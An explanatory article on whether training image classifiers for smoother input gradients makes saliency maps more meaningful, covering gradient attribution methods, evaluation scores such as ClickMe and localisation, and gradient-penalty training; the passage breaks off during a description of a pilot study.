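# Does Training for Smoother Input Gradients Make Saliency Maps More Meaningful?

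## Input gradients, saliency maps and the meanings of "smooth"

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of classes. A saliency map shows, for one image, how strongly one of those scores responds to each pixel. Researchers use these maps to see which parts of a photograph a prediction depends on, such as whether a network that outputs "gazelle" responds to the animal or to the grass behind it. Maps from ordinarily trained neural networks look mostly like noise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks whose outputs change less under small changes to the input, and found their maps visibly cleaner. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, similarly found that the gradients of networks trained on deliberately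 altered images followed edges and other visible features, while those of standard networks had no coherent pattern. Both groups were reporting visual impressions. Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about the maps, and Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory. Later work uses "smooth" in at least three senses and "meaningful" in at least four.

### From a class score to a picture

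The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S(x) is the network's score for the class in question and x is the list of all pixel values in the image. A colour image has three values per pixel, and so three derivatives per pixel. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when one value changes by a tiny amount and the rest stay fixed. Back-propagation, which also computes gradients during training, gives all the derivatives in a single backward pass, whereas estimating them by changing each value slightly would require rerunning the network for every value.

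*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) argued for using these derivatives by starting with a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. The paper's saliency maps show the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel.

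The last step varies. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that adds up the three colour values, caps them at the 99th percentile and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Without the cap, a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues noted in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Rescaling removes the gradient's overall size, so a training method that only shrank every derivative by the same factor, even a factor of 100, would not change the map.

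### Gradients of the logit, the log-probability and the loss

Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the raw class scores, or logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, into probabilities: y_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of true class c equals −log y_c. A saliency map can start from any of these quantities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relations between their gradients, which come down to one formula:

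∇ log y_c = ∇z_c − Σᵢ yᵢ ∇zᵢ

The log-probability gradient is the logit gradient of class c minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. The loss gradient is the negative of the log-probability gradient, and the probability gradient is the log-probability gradient multiplied by y_c. The loss, the log-probability and the probability of the true class therefore give the same map after absolute values and rescaling.

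A saliency map computed from a logit can differ from one computed from the loss. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises every logit at the same rate, say 3 units per unit of brightness. The probabilities do not change, so the loss map leaves that pixel blank, while the logit map gives it a value of 3. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) makes the general objection that adding any function g(x) to all of a network's logits leaves every probability and loss gradient unchanged but shifts each logit gradient by ∇g, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this to VGG19, a standard image classifier, producing a slightly modified copy with the same final outputs but different logit-based attributions.

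Using logits avoids two problems with probabilities. In a companion experiment, Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image with the highest score for a class, and they avoided the probability because it can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. Also, when y_c is close to 1, the weighted average in the formula is close to ∇z_c and the difference nearly vanishes, so the loss gradient may be small because the network is confident rather than because its logits respond weakly to the input. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities but make an exception for methods with such vanishing gradients.

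Published studies take gradients of different quantities, and this alone can make their saliency maps differ. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines the gradient map using the gradient of the logit, whereas Tsipras and colleagues display the loss gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez mainly penalised the loss gradient during training and left penalties on logits to future work. For their pictures, they used the gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's output.

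### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

A raw gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show that this can mislead, using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input that could have raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. In general, the attributions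 add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. The attributions depend on the baseline, however. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, the black pixels of a black camera get exactly zero. The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples, and offer four characterisations of their own.

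SmoothGrad aims to reduce noise in saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image slightly towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives changed markedly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They conjectured that much of the noise in saliency maps is meaningless local variation of this kind. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps computed from n copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking results, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. They judged the results by eye because there was no ground truth. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that some noisy copies fall outside the valid range of inputs,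 which adds noise to the map. The share of this added noise was as high as 12.62 per cent in one simple experiment.

SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image, without changing the network. Since the average of derivatives is the derivative of the average, the result is, up to sampling error, the ordinary gradient of another model, whose output is the original network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) describe it this way in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. But anyone who deploys the original network still gets its sensitivities. Ross and Doshi-Velez objected that smoothing afterwards may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, and proposed training a smoother network so that its unprocessed gradient is clean. Researchers do this with gradient penalties (terms in the training loss that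 grow with the input gradient), adversarial training (training on inputs altered to raise the loss) or random noise. When Smilkov and colleagues combined training on noisy images with SmoothGrad, the maps were cleaner than with either alone. However, a clean map from a retrained network is evidence only about that network, which may rely on different features from the one it replaced.

Hidden sensitivity matters in practice because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network misclassifies them. One simple way to make them, the fast gradient sign method, raises or lowers each pixel value by the same small amount ε, following the sign of the loss gradient. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so individually tiny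 derivatives can add up to a large change. Smaller input gradients weaken this attack, so networks with smaller gradients came to interest people who wanted robustness as well as those who wanted readable maps.

### Three senses of "smooth"

A model can be called smooth if its input gradient is small, or if the gradient changes slowly as the input changes (low curvature). A saliency map can be called smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar values (spatial smoothness). Smilkov and colleagues blamed noisy maps on fluctuating gradients, which is a matter of curvature. But for future training methods, they suggested penalising the size of the derivatives and, to make maps spatially coherent, separately penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

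A function can have smaller gradients than another but much higher curvature. The derivative of 0.01 sin(100x) is cos(100x), which never exceeds 1 in size but changes sign every π/100, or about 0.031 units. The derivative of 5x is 5 everywhere. The sine is therefore smoother by a factor of at least five if smoothness means small gradients, but far rougher if it means low curvature, since its second derivative reaches 100 and the line's is 0. The sine's saliency value is 1 at x = 0, about 0 at x = 0.016 and about −1 at x = 0.031. Yet x hardly affects the output, which always stays between −0.01 and 0.01.

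SmoothGrad handles this case well. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 multiplies the sine's derivative by exp(−4.5), about 0.011, and leaves the line's derivative at 5. If the sine is made a hundred times taller, so that it becomes sin(100x), its averaged derivative is at most about 1.1, still well below 5. But a step from x = 0 to x = 0.016 raises the sine by 1 and the line by only 0.08. The average hides a sensitivity that an attacker could exploit, which is a simple example of Ross and Doshi-Velez's objection.

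Spatial smoothness describes how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel, so it requires more than one input. A linear model whose weights alternate between 0 and 0.001 across neighboring pixels has a small gradient and zero curvature, but its saliency map is a stark checkerboard after rescaling. Conversely, if a model's output is 0.01 sin(100m), where m is the average brightness of the image, every pixel has the same derivative and the map is uniform, even though that derivative keeps changing sign as the image brightens.

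ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients change in jumps and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Measuring curvature at a single point therefore almost always gives zero. Researchers can instead compare gradients a small step apart, or replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, as Srinivas and Fleuret did for a training method that needs second derivatives.

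### Four properties of a map

People who call a saliency map meaningful may mean that it has any of four properties. A map is recognisable if a person can make out features of the object in it, and sparse if a few pixels hold most of its total score. It is stable if it changes little when the image changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. It is faithful if it marks the pixels that the model's prediction depends on.

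A saliency map can be recognisable, sparse and stable and still be unfaithful. Srinivas and Fleuret's construction adds the same function g to every logit, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Suppose g(x) = k(d·x), where d is an image of a thin line drawing of a bird and k is a large number. The gradient of g is kd for every input, so the logit map of any photograph, even one of a bus, shows the bird drawing. This construction doesn't affect loss gradients, but the same paper shows that they can also differ considerably between models with similar losses.

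A faithful map need not show anything recognisable. A model that tells day from night by average brightness depends equally on every pixel, so its faithful map is uniform rather than sparse. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the scattered pixels in noisy maps are central to how the network decides. A faithful map may also highlight pixels outside the object. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method also marked pixels on the leaf, and they accept that such context may contribute to the prediction.

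Sparsity alone is easy to produce, since one extreme pixel is enough to make a map sparse if no cut-off is applied. The gradient method also doesn't guarantee sparsity, as Mucsányi and colleagues note that the linear approximation behind a gradient map can be dense and, with many inputs, hard to interpret.

Stability can even conflict with faithfulness. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs, its gradient points entirely to the first input at (1.00, 0.99) and entirely to the second at (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 at both points, but the map flips because the model has switched from one input to the other. A map that stayed the same would be wrong at one of the two points. A stable map can also be unfaithful. The gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0 everywhere around x = 2, so the map there is perfectly stable but assigns no importance to the function's only input.

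Recognisability is the easiest of the four to judge, because anyone can look at a map, and researchers have since devised scores for it. Faithfulness is much harder to judge. Even an exact derivative does not guarantee it, because, as Mucsányi and colleagues stress, the gradient gives the true response to infinitesimal changes in single pixels, which is very different from the causes of a prediction. The obvious test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the class score falls, but it may fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method. When a map highlights what a person would have looked at, people may conclude that the network relies on it too, which the textbook treats as a severe case of confirmation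 bias.

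## How researchers judge whether a map shows recognisable features

The first reports that smoother networks produce clearer maps relied on visual inspection. Researchers have since added scores that compare a map with a photograph, an outline of the object, or a record of what people find important in the image. These scores measure different things, and a picture computed without any classifier can do well on several of them.

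### Visual inspection

To compare networks by eye, researchers compute the input gradient for a few images, rescale each gradient into a picture and show it next to the original image. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* for small photographs from ten classes and for house numbers from street views. For each dataset they trained one network in the ordinary way and four adversarially, with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. The budget is the largest change that adversarial training allows to each pixel value. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noisy versions of the images, whereas the adversarially trained networks' gradients matched the images well, even at the smallest budget. That budget gave little robustness. Attacks of up to 8 levels cut the accuracy of the network trained with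 it on the photographs from 91 to 4.5 per cent.

They also judged images that they had altered by up to 32 levels per pixel value, following the gradient step by step to mislead the network. The changes looked like random noise with the ordinary network, but with the adversarially trained ones, a cat came to resemble a dog and a truck came to resemble a car. Srinivas and colleagues point out that researchers have used the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for both this effect and recognisable features in maps, and they group the sharper look of SmoothGrad pictures with these two effects. The effects are related, but an altered image adds up many gradients, each taken at a different point, so its resemblance to a dog is only indirect evidence about the map of the original cat image.

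Visual inspection can mislead because authors choose which images to print and how to rescale them. Viewers who see the photograph next to the map also know what to look for, so they may see a beak where the map shows only an unclear patch. A stricter test would show people the map alone and count how often they name the right class. Overall impressions also combine separate properties, such as sharpness and completeness. In a rating study in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants often described maps from adversarially trained networks as "sharper but incomplete".

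### Similarity between a gradient and an image

The simplest numerical score is cosine similarity. It treats the gradient g and the image x as two long lists of numbers and computes

g·x / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

Here g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g. The result runs from −1 to 1, and the overall size of the gradient has no effect on it. (The alignment score of Etmann and colleagues is a close relative that divides by ‖g‖ alone.)

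Cosine similarity is high when a map is bright where the photograph is bright, even if the map doesn't mark the object. A photograph of a black bird against a white sky, reduced to four pixels, might have the values (1, 1, 1, 0). A map that marks only the bird, (0, 0, 0, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0 with this image, while a uniform map, (1, 1, 1, 1), which marks nothing in particular, gets 0.87. Subtracting the average from each list first changes the bird map's score from 0 to −1, because the map is bright where the photograph is dark. Ignoring the sign then gives it a perfect score of 1. A reported cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the averages were subtracted and the sign ignored.

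The size of the cosine is also hard to interpret. For an image with 150,528 values, a map of random positive and negative numbers typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 in absolute value, so even a cosine of 0.05 is about twenty times larger than such noise typically produces. But exceeding that value is a weak test, because a random pattern of large blotches has far fewer independent values and can have a much larger cosine with a photograph by chance.

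Cosine similarity compares only pixels at the same position, so a thin outline shifted by one pixel can score zero. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is less sensitive to such shifts. It passes two pictures through a neural network already trained on photographs and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. It adds up the squared differences, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original. Lower values mean greater similarity, and a distance of 0 means that the responses are identical.

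A researcher must turn a gradient into a picture before applying LPIPS, so the rescaling affects this result too. The LPIPS weights were fitted to human judgements of distorted photographs, and applying them to gradient maps, which look quite different, assumes that those judgements carry over. A more basic problem is that a copy of the input photograph, which can be made without a classifier, would get a perfect score on both measures, with a cosine of 1 and an LPIPS distance of 0.

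Srinivas and colleagues compare the classifier's gradient with that of a generative model, which learns how probable different images are, instead of with the photograph. The generative model's gradient gives the change in pixel values that would most increase the image's probability. The researchers proposed this measure because earlier work had described the alignment only qualitatively, which made it hard to explain. A map that copies the photograph no longer gets the best score automatically. However, an image's probability depends on its background as well as its object, so the gradient of a classifier that rightly ignores the sky may differ from the generative model's gradient there. This fits poorly with their own hypothesis that perceptually aligned gradients highlight only the parts of an image that distinguish its class. Errors in the generative model also carry over to its gradient.

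### Localisation against boxes, masks and grids

Localisation scores measure whether a map's high values fall on the object. They require a box around the object or a mask that follows its contour, usually drawn by a person.

In the pointing game, the researcher finds the pixel with the highest value in the map and counts a hit if it lies inside the object's outline. The other pixels don't affect the result. The score is the share of hits over many images. The score expected by chance depends on the size of the objects. If the outlines cover 40 per cent of the image on average, randomly chosen pixels will hit 40 per cent of the time. Always choosing the central pixel will usually do better, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

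Overlap scores take more of the map into account. The researcher keeps the pixels above some threshold, draws a box around them and compares it with a box drawn by a person. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a value above 0.5 commonly counts as a success. Suppose a bird fills a box of 60 by 60 pixels and the map marks only its head, in a box of 20 by 20. The score is 400/3,600, or 0.11, so the map fails, although it would pass the pointing game. Overlap scores favour maps that cover the whole object and can penalise sparse ones, and they also change with the pixel threshold.

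Aggarwal and colleagues applied this test to a standard collection of bird photographs. They trained versions of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, either ordinarily or adversarially with budgets they label 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives their results in per cent. The last column, which is the third divided by the fourth, is the share of correctly classified images for which the box was good.

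| Training | Good box | Good box and correct class | Correct class | Good box, if class correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.37 | 50.00 | 81.12 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 77.93 | 61.03 | 78.69 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial, 1 | 74.55 | 55.89 | 75.88 | 73.7 |
| Adversarial, 2 | 69.93 | 50.10 | 70.02 | 71.6 |

Light adversarial training improved the boxes by more than 17 percentage points, and stronger training improved them less. Much of this is not visible in the middle column, which is a common way to report such results. There, the ordinary network and the most strongly trained one score practically the same, because the second draws better boxes but classifies fewer birds correctly. The evidence for input gradients is weaker than it looks in the table, because Aggarwal and colleagues do not specify how they computed the boxes. They note that most earlier work on this task used class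 activation mapping, which builds a coarse map from a network's late layers, and they may have done the same.

A third type of test puts images of different classes into one grid. In a two-by-two grid, the researcher computes the map for the class of one image, such as a gazelle, and measures what share of the positive scores falls in that image's cell. A map that ignores the class gets about 25 per cent on average. The test can therefore expose a method that highlights every object regardless of class, which a test based on a box around a single object can miss. It also needs no hand-drawn outlines. But the network was not trained on such grids, so its response to one may not reflect how it treats a normal photograph. The test also does not measure recognisability itself, since scattered dots score 100 per cent if they all lie in the right cell.

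### Agreement with what people find important

A box drawn around an object treats all its parts alike, but people recognise a dog more readily from its face than from its flank. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) describes Clicktionary, a game built to record such differences. One player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for identifying the object. These parts appear on an empty canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that players mark it. The resulting maps were at best weakly related to maps of what stands out in the image, so they reflect more than visual prominence.

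Clicktionary covered 200 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its successor, ClickMe, replaced the second player with the network VGG16 and covered 196,499 images. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used both to test 84 neural networks. For the ClickMe score, they computed each network's input-gradient map for an image, ranked the pixels from least to most important, and did the same with the average human map. They averaged the Spearman correlation between the two rankings over images and divided it by 0.66, the typical correlation between the maps of two random halves of the participants. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that a network's maps match human maps as closely as the maps from the two halves match each other. The best network, DenseNet121, scored only 38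 per cent, a raw correlation of about 0.25.

Because the score uses ranks, a few extreme pixels cannot dominate it, but it also ignores how concentrated a map is. Pixel scores of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 400) give the same result. All background pixels count, even where their order is mostly noise. The human maps are also imprecise at the level of single pixels, which could lower the scores of finely detailed gradient maps. Fel and colleagues checked this by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, and their main finding held at both scales. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent, had an agreement of only 22 per cent.

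They then trained networks to agree with people, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds to the training loss a term for the difference between the network's gradient map and the human map, computed at several resolutions so that the two need not match pixel by pixel. Before comparing the maps, it gives both the same average and spread and keeps only the above-average parts. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, agreement with ClickMe rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and classification accuracy also improved.

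After such training, a high ClickMe score is no longer independent evidence that the network works as people do, since the training rewarded it directly. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they showed 199 people between 1 and 100 per cent of each image's most important pixels and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether the image contained an animal. The networks did the same task. As more of the image became visible, the harmonized vision transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although no term in the training loss rewarded this. So the method changed the network's decisions as well as its maps. The experiment also shows why comparing maps is not enough, since the same region can be important to two observers who use it differently.

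Models that agree more with human importance maps may not score higher on other measures of human-likeness either. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found no significant correlation across 42 models between this agreement and any of several such measures, including similarity to brain recordings and to people's classification errors. But they used a very strict significance threshold to allow for the many comparisons. With 42 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to pass it, so they could have missed moderate correlations.

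### Robust networks and human importance maps

Fel and colleagues' 84 networks include 13 trained for robustness to noise or adversarial examples. The paper's text gives no separate scores for these, but none can have exceeded DenseNet121's 38 per cent. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report a result more favourable to adversarial training. Of the networks they compared with the human maps in ClickMe, an adversarially trained ResNet50 agreed best, accounting for about half of the variance in those maps. More accurate networks agreed much less.

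The two results are hard to compare because the 2025 comparison used smoothed gradients and a different set of networks, and a share of variance may not be on the same scale as a share of human agreement. It is also unclear how much of the top network's lead comes from its adversarial training, since the networks in the comparison differ in architecture, training data and accuracy. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train the same architecture with and without adversarial training and score both versions on the same human maps.

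In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) came closer to such a design by training four versions of one ResNet with different perturbation budgets. But they compared the human ClickMe maps with adversarial attacks instead of saliency maps. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered a network's decision and correlated it with the image's ClickMe map. Attacks on the four robust networks agreed moderately with the human maps, but still altered the surroundings at least as much as the object. Among ordinary networks, the correlation varied widely. It was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network, and −0.15 for a large transformer, the most accurate model in the study.

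Saliency maps from networks that are smooth by construction also agree comparatively well with people. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) study networks whose outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. This keeps the networks smooth by limiting the gradient's norm to at most 1. Their saliency maps agreed with ClickMe better than those of all the unharmonized networks that Fel and colleagues had tested, and better than those of a harmonized ResNet50, even though the training used no human maps. The smooth network had the same number of layers and neurons as the ordinary ResNet50 it was compared with, but it also used a different loss and different activation functions. Serrurier and colleagues credit both the loss, which comes from the theory of optimal transport, and the limit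 on the gradient, so we cannot tell from this result what small gradients achieve alone. The smooth network was also less accurate on ImageNet, at 67 per cent against 75.

Researchers still use the ClickMe protocol. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies it to joint energy models, which learn to model images as well as classify them. Other recent work compares the decisions of robust networks with those of people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 stimuli. The classifiers agreed with human judgements between 60.7 and 73.2 per cent of the time, well below the estimated ceiling of 86 to 88 per cent, and the more robust ones were not better aligned. A robust network may still classify images quite differently from a person even if its maps are recognisable.

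### Sparsity and the Gini index

Sparsity is a separate property, but it often appears alongside recognisability in claims about saliency maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, describes earlier findings that adversarial training leads to "sparse, perceptually aligned, and hence more interpretable" maps. The usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. For n pixels with non-negative scores v₁ to vₙ, it is

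G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ vᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of pixels, counting each pair twice. In the map (0, 0, 0, 1), the bright pixel differs by 1 from each of the three others, so the numerator is 6. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so the index is 6/8 = 0.75. In the map (1, 1, 1, 1), all pixels are equal, so the index is 0. The largest possible value is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four pixels and almost 1 for a full-sized image.

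Multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves the index unchanged, so smaller gradients are not automatically sparser. Low-level noise reduces the index considerably. The scores (1, 1, 1, 7) have the same bright spot as before, with 70 per cent of the total, but an index of only 0.45. Capping the highest values before drawing a map can also reduce the index, so index values from capped and uncapped maps are not comparable.

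The index does not depend on where the bright pixels are. The map (0, 0, 0, 1) scores 0.75 whether the fourth pixel belongs to the bird or to the sky, and shuffling a map's pixels destroys any picture in it without changing the index. A high score therefore does not show that a map highlights the object. Serrurier and colleagues describe the ImageNet maps of their ordinary ResNet50 as sparse and uninformative, with the most important pixels often outside the object.

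### Baseline maps

Researchers need to compare any of these scores with those of simple pictures that contain no information about the classifier. One such picture is an edge map, which marks places where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. It shows an object's outline clearly enough to pass visual inspection. When the background of a photograph is blurred, most edges lie on the subject, so an edge map may also do well at the pointing game. If a network's saliency map scores no better than an edge map, its score is not evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

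Another useful baseline is a box at the centre of the image. Suppose an image is 100 by 100 pixels and the object fills a 60 by 60 box centred 10 pixels to the right of the middle and 10 pixels below it. A central box of the same size shares 2,500 pixels with the object's box, and the two cover 4,700 pixels in total. The intersection over union is therefore 0.53, which counts as a success. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary network's 60 per cent success rate a fixed central box would have matched.

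For human importance maps, Fel and colleagues included a baseline. They averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and used it as the prediction for every image, regardless of content. This average is brightest near the centre, probably because objects in ImageNet tend to be there. Half of the 84 networks agreed with people no better than this fixed map did.

A score is more convincing if it beats such baselines, but this does not show that the network depends on the pixels the map marks. Researchers test that dependence with other methods, including removing pixels and randomising the network's weights.

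### Comparing maps from two models

A retrained network may rely on different features from the original, so comparing their maps also compares the networks. Suppose the original network recognises gazelles largely by the grass, and adversarial training makes it rely on the animal. A faithful map marks the grass for the first network and the gazelle for the second. The localisation score rises, although both maps describe their networks equally accurately. The higher score reflects a change in the features the network uses. That change may well be an improvement, but it does not make gradients better at explaining networks.

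Comparing maps is also harder when two networks differ in accuracy, because the true-class map for a misclassified image does not explain the network's actual prediction. Restricting the comparison to images that both networks classify correctly avoids this, but leaves a sample of easier images. The scale of the gradients can also distort a comparison. If one network's gradients are a hundred times smaller than another's, the distances between its maps will tend to be smaller too, unless the maps are rescaled. Serrurier and colleagues therefore separate measures that can be compared between networks from those that depend on the model, and in one case they replace a distance between maps with a rank correlation to make the measure comparable across networks.

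When a saliency map agrees poorly with people, the network may be relying on different features than people do. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that vision transformers trained without harmonization often rely on backgrounds and watermarks. A faithful map of a network that relies on a watermark would highlight the watermark and therefore get a low ClickMe score.

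## Penalising the input gradient during training

The most direct way to get small input gradients is to include them in the quantity that training minimises. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained their networks to minimise

H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖²

Here H(y, ŷ) is the cross-entropy between the true label y and the network's probabilities ŷ. The second term, the gradient penalty, is the sum of the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to all pixel values, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. If λ is zero, the penalty vanishes and training is ordinary.

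Drucker and Le Cun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1992, before saliency maps for deep networks. They called it "double backpropagation" and used it with a squared-error loss to make networks more accurate on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez used it 25 years later to make networks more robust and their gradients easier to read.

### One training step and its cost

A training step starts as usual, with the network computing its probabilities and loss for a batch of images. A backward pass then gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the program squares and adds them to get the penalty. A second backward pass goes back through this entire calculation, including the first backward pass, to find how the total changes with each of the network's weights. The optimiser then adjusts the weights. For one image and one weight w, the penalty adds the following to the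 derivative that the optimiser uses:

2λ Σ_d (∂H/∂x_d) (∂²H/∂w∂x_d)

The last factor is a second derivative, the rate at which the loss's sensitivity to pixel d changes as w changes. The optimiser needs it to adjust the weights in a way that makes the gradient smaller. The software computes only the weighted sum, not the full table of second derivatives, which keeps the computation manageable. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in normal training, compared with about three times as long for their version of adversarial training. The penalty also requires the software to store a larger computation, and not all software could differentiate every operation twice.

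A network can reduce its loss gradient by responding less steeply to the input or by giving the true class a higher probability. Take a model with one input x and one weight w that gives the true class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). The derivative of its loss is −w(1 − p), whose size shrinks if w gets smaller or p gets closer to 1. At x = 1, raising w from 1 to 5 makes the logit five times as sensitive to the input, but the size of the loss gradient falls from 0.27 to 0.03 because p is now almost 1. At x = 0.1, where p is much lower, the same change raises the size of the loss gradient from 0.48 to 1.89. The penalty therefore discourages steep responses mainly on images where the network gives the true class a lower probability.

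Ross and Doshi-Velez also varied λ. Larger values gave smaller gradients and better accuracy under attack, but the networks took longer to become accurate on normal images. With the largest values, accuracy was the same on normal and altered images, and the gradients of all the log-probabilities tended to become equal. If they were exactly equal, they would have to be zero, since the probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. The network's output would then not depend on the image, so small alterations could not lower its accuracy and its saliency map would be blank. For their main experiments, the researchers chose the λ that gave the best accuracy under attack while keeping the network at least 97 per cent as accurate on normal images. They did not choose it by the look of the maps, although they report that the readability of the gradients tended to increase with accuracy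 under attack.

### Experiments on digits and letters

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three datasets of small greyscale images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For each dataset, they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: normally, with the gradient penalty, adversarially, and by defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened probabilities of an earlier copy. They then used each network's gradients to alter test images and tested all four networks on the altered images.

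The penalised networks performed well on images altered to fool the other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better when the alterations were no larger than those used in its training, but the penalty generally did better on larger ones. The penalised networks remained vulnerable to attacks based on their own gradients. Images altered this way also fooled all the other networks, which suggests that the penalised networks' gradients pointed to features the others also used.

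The distilled networks show that a small loss gradient does not make a network smooth. On MNIST and notMNIST, their loss gradients were often so close to zero that the computer rounded them to zero, and attacks based on them left the images unchanged. But when images were altered using another network's gradients, the distilled networks generally misclassified them at least as often as the undefended network did. Their gradients towards the wrong classes were also larger than any other network's, by many orders of magnitude. Distillation had made the networks extremely confident but no less sensitive to changes in the input. In the penalised networks, both kinds of gradient were moderate.

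To compare the maps, Ross and Doshi-Velez printed input gradients from each type of network side by side. Those of the penalised networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but the researchers write that they "cannot make any quantitative claims". They found the adversarially trained networks' gradients only slightly more readable than those of normal networks. This is weak evidence about adversarial training in its current form, however, because their version altered each image in a single step, mixed the results with normal images, and left gradients about as large as those of normal networks. Later versions search for the worst alteration over several steps and make gradients far smaller.

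### The pilot study with 11 people

Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed 11 people 30 images each, which the researchers had altered until a network classified them as a chosen target digit. On MNIST, the researchers changed one or two pixels at a time, and on SVHN they changed the whole image in small steps. The networks were normal, distilled or penalised. Participants did not know the original digit. They typed the two digits they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely predict, or "N/A" if none seemed plausible.

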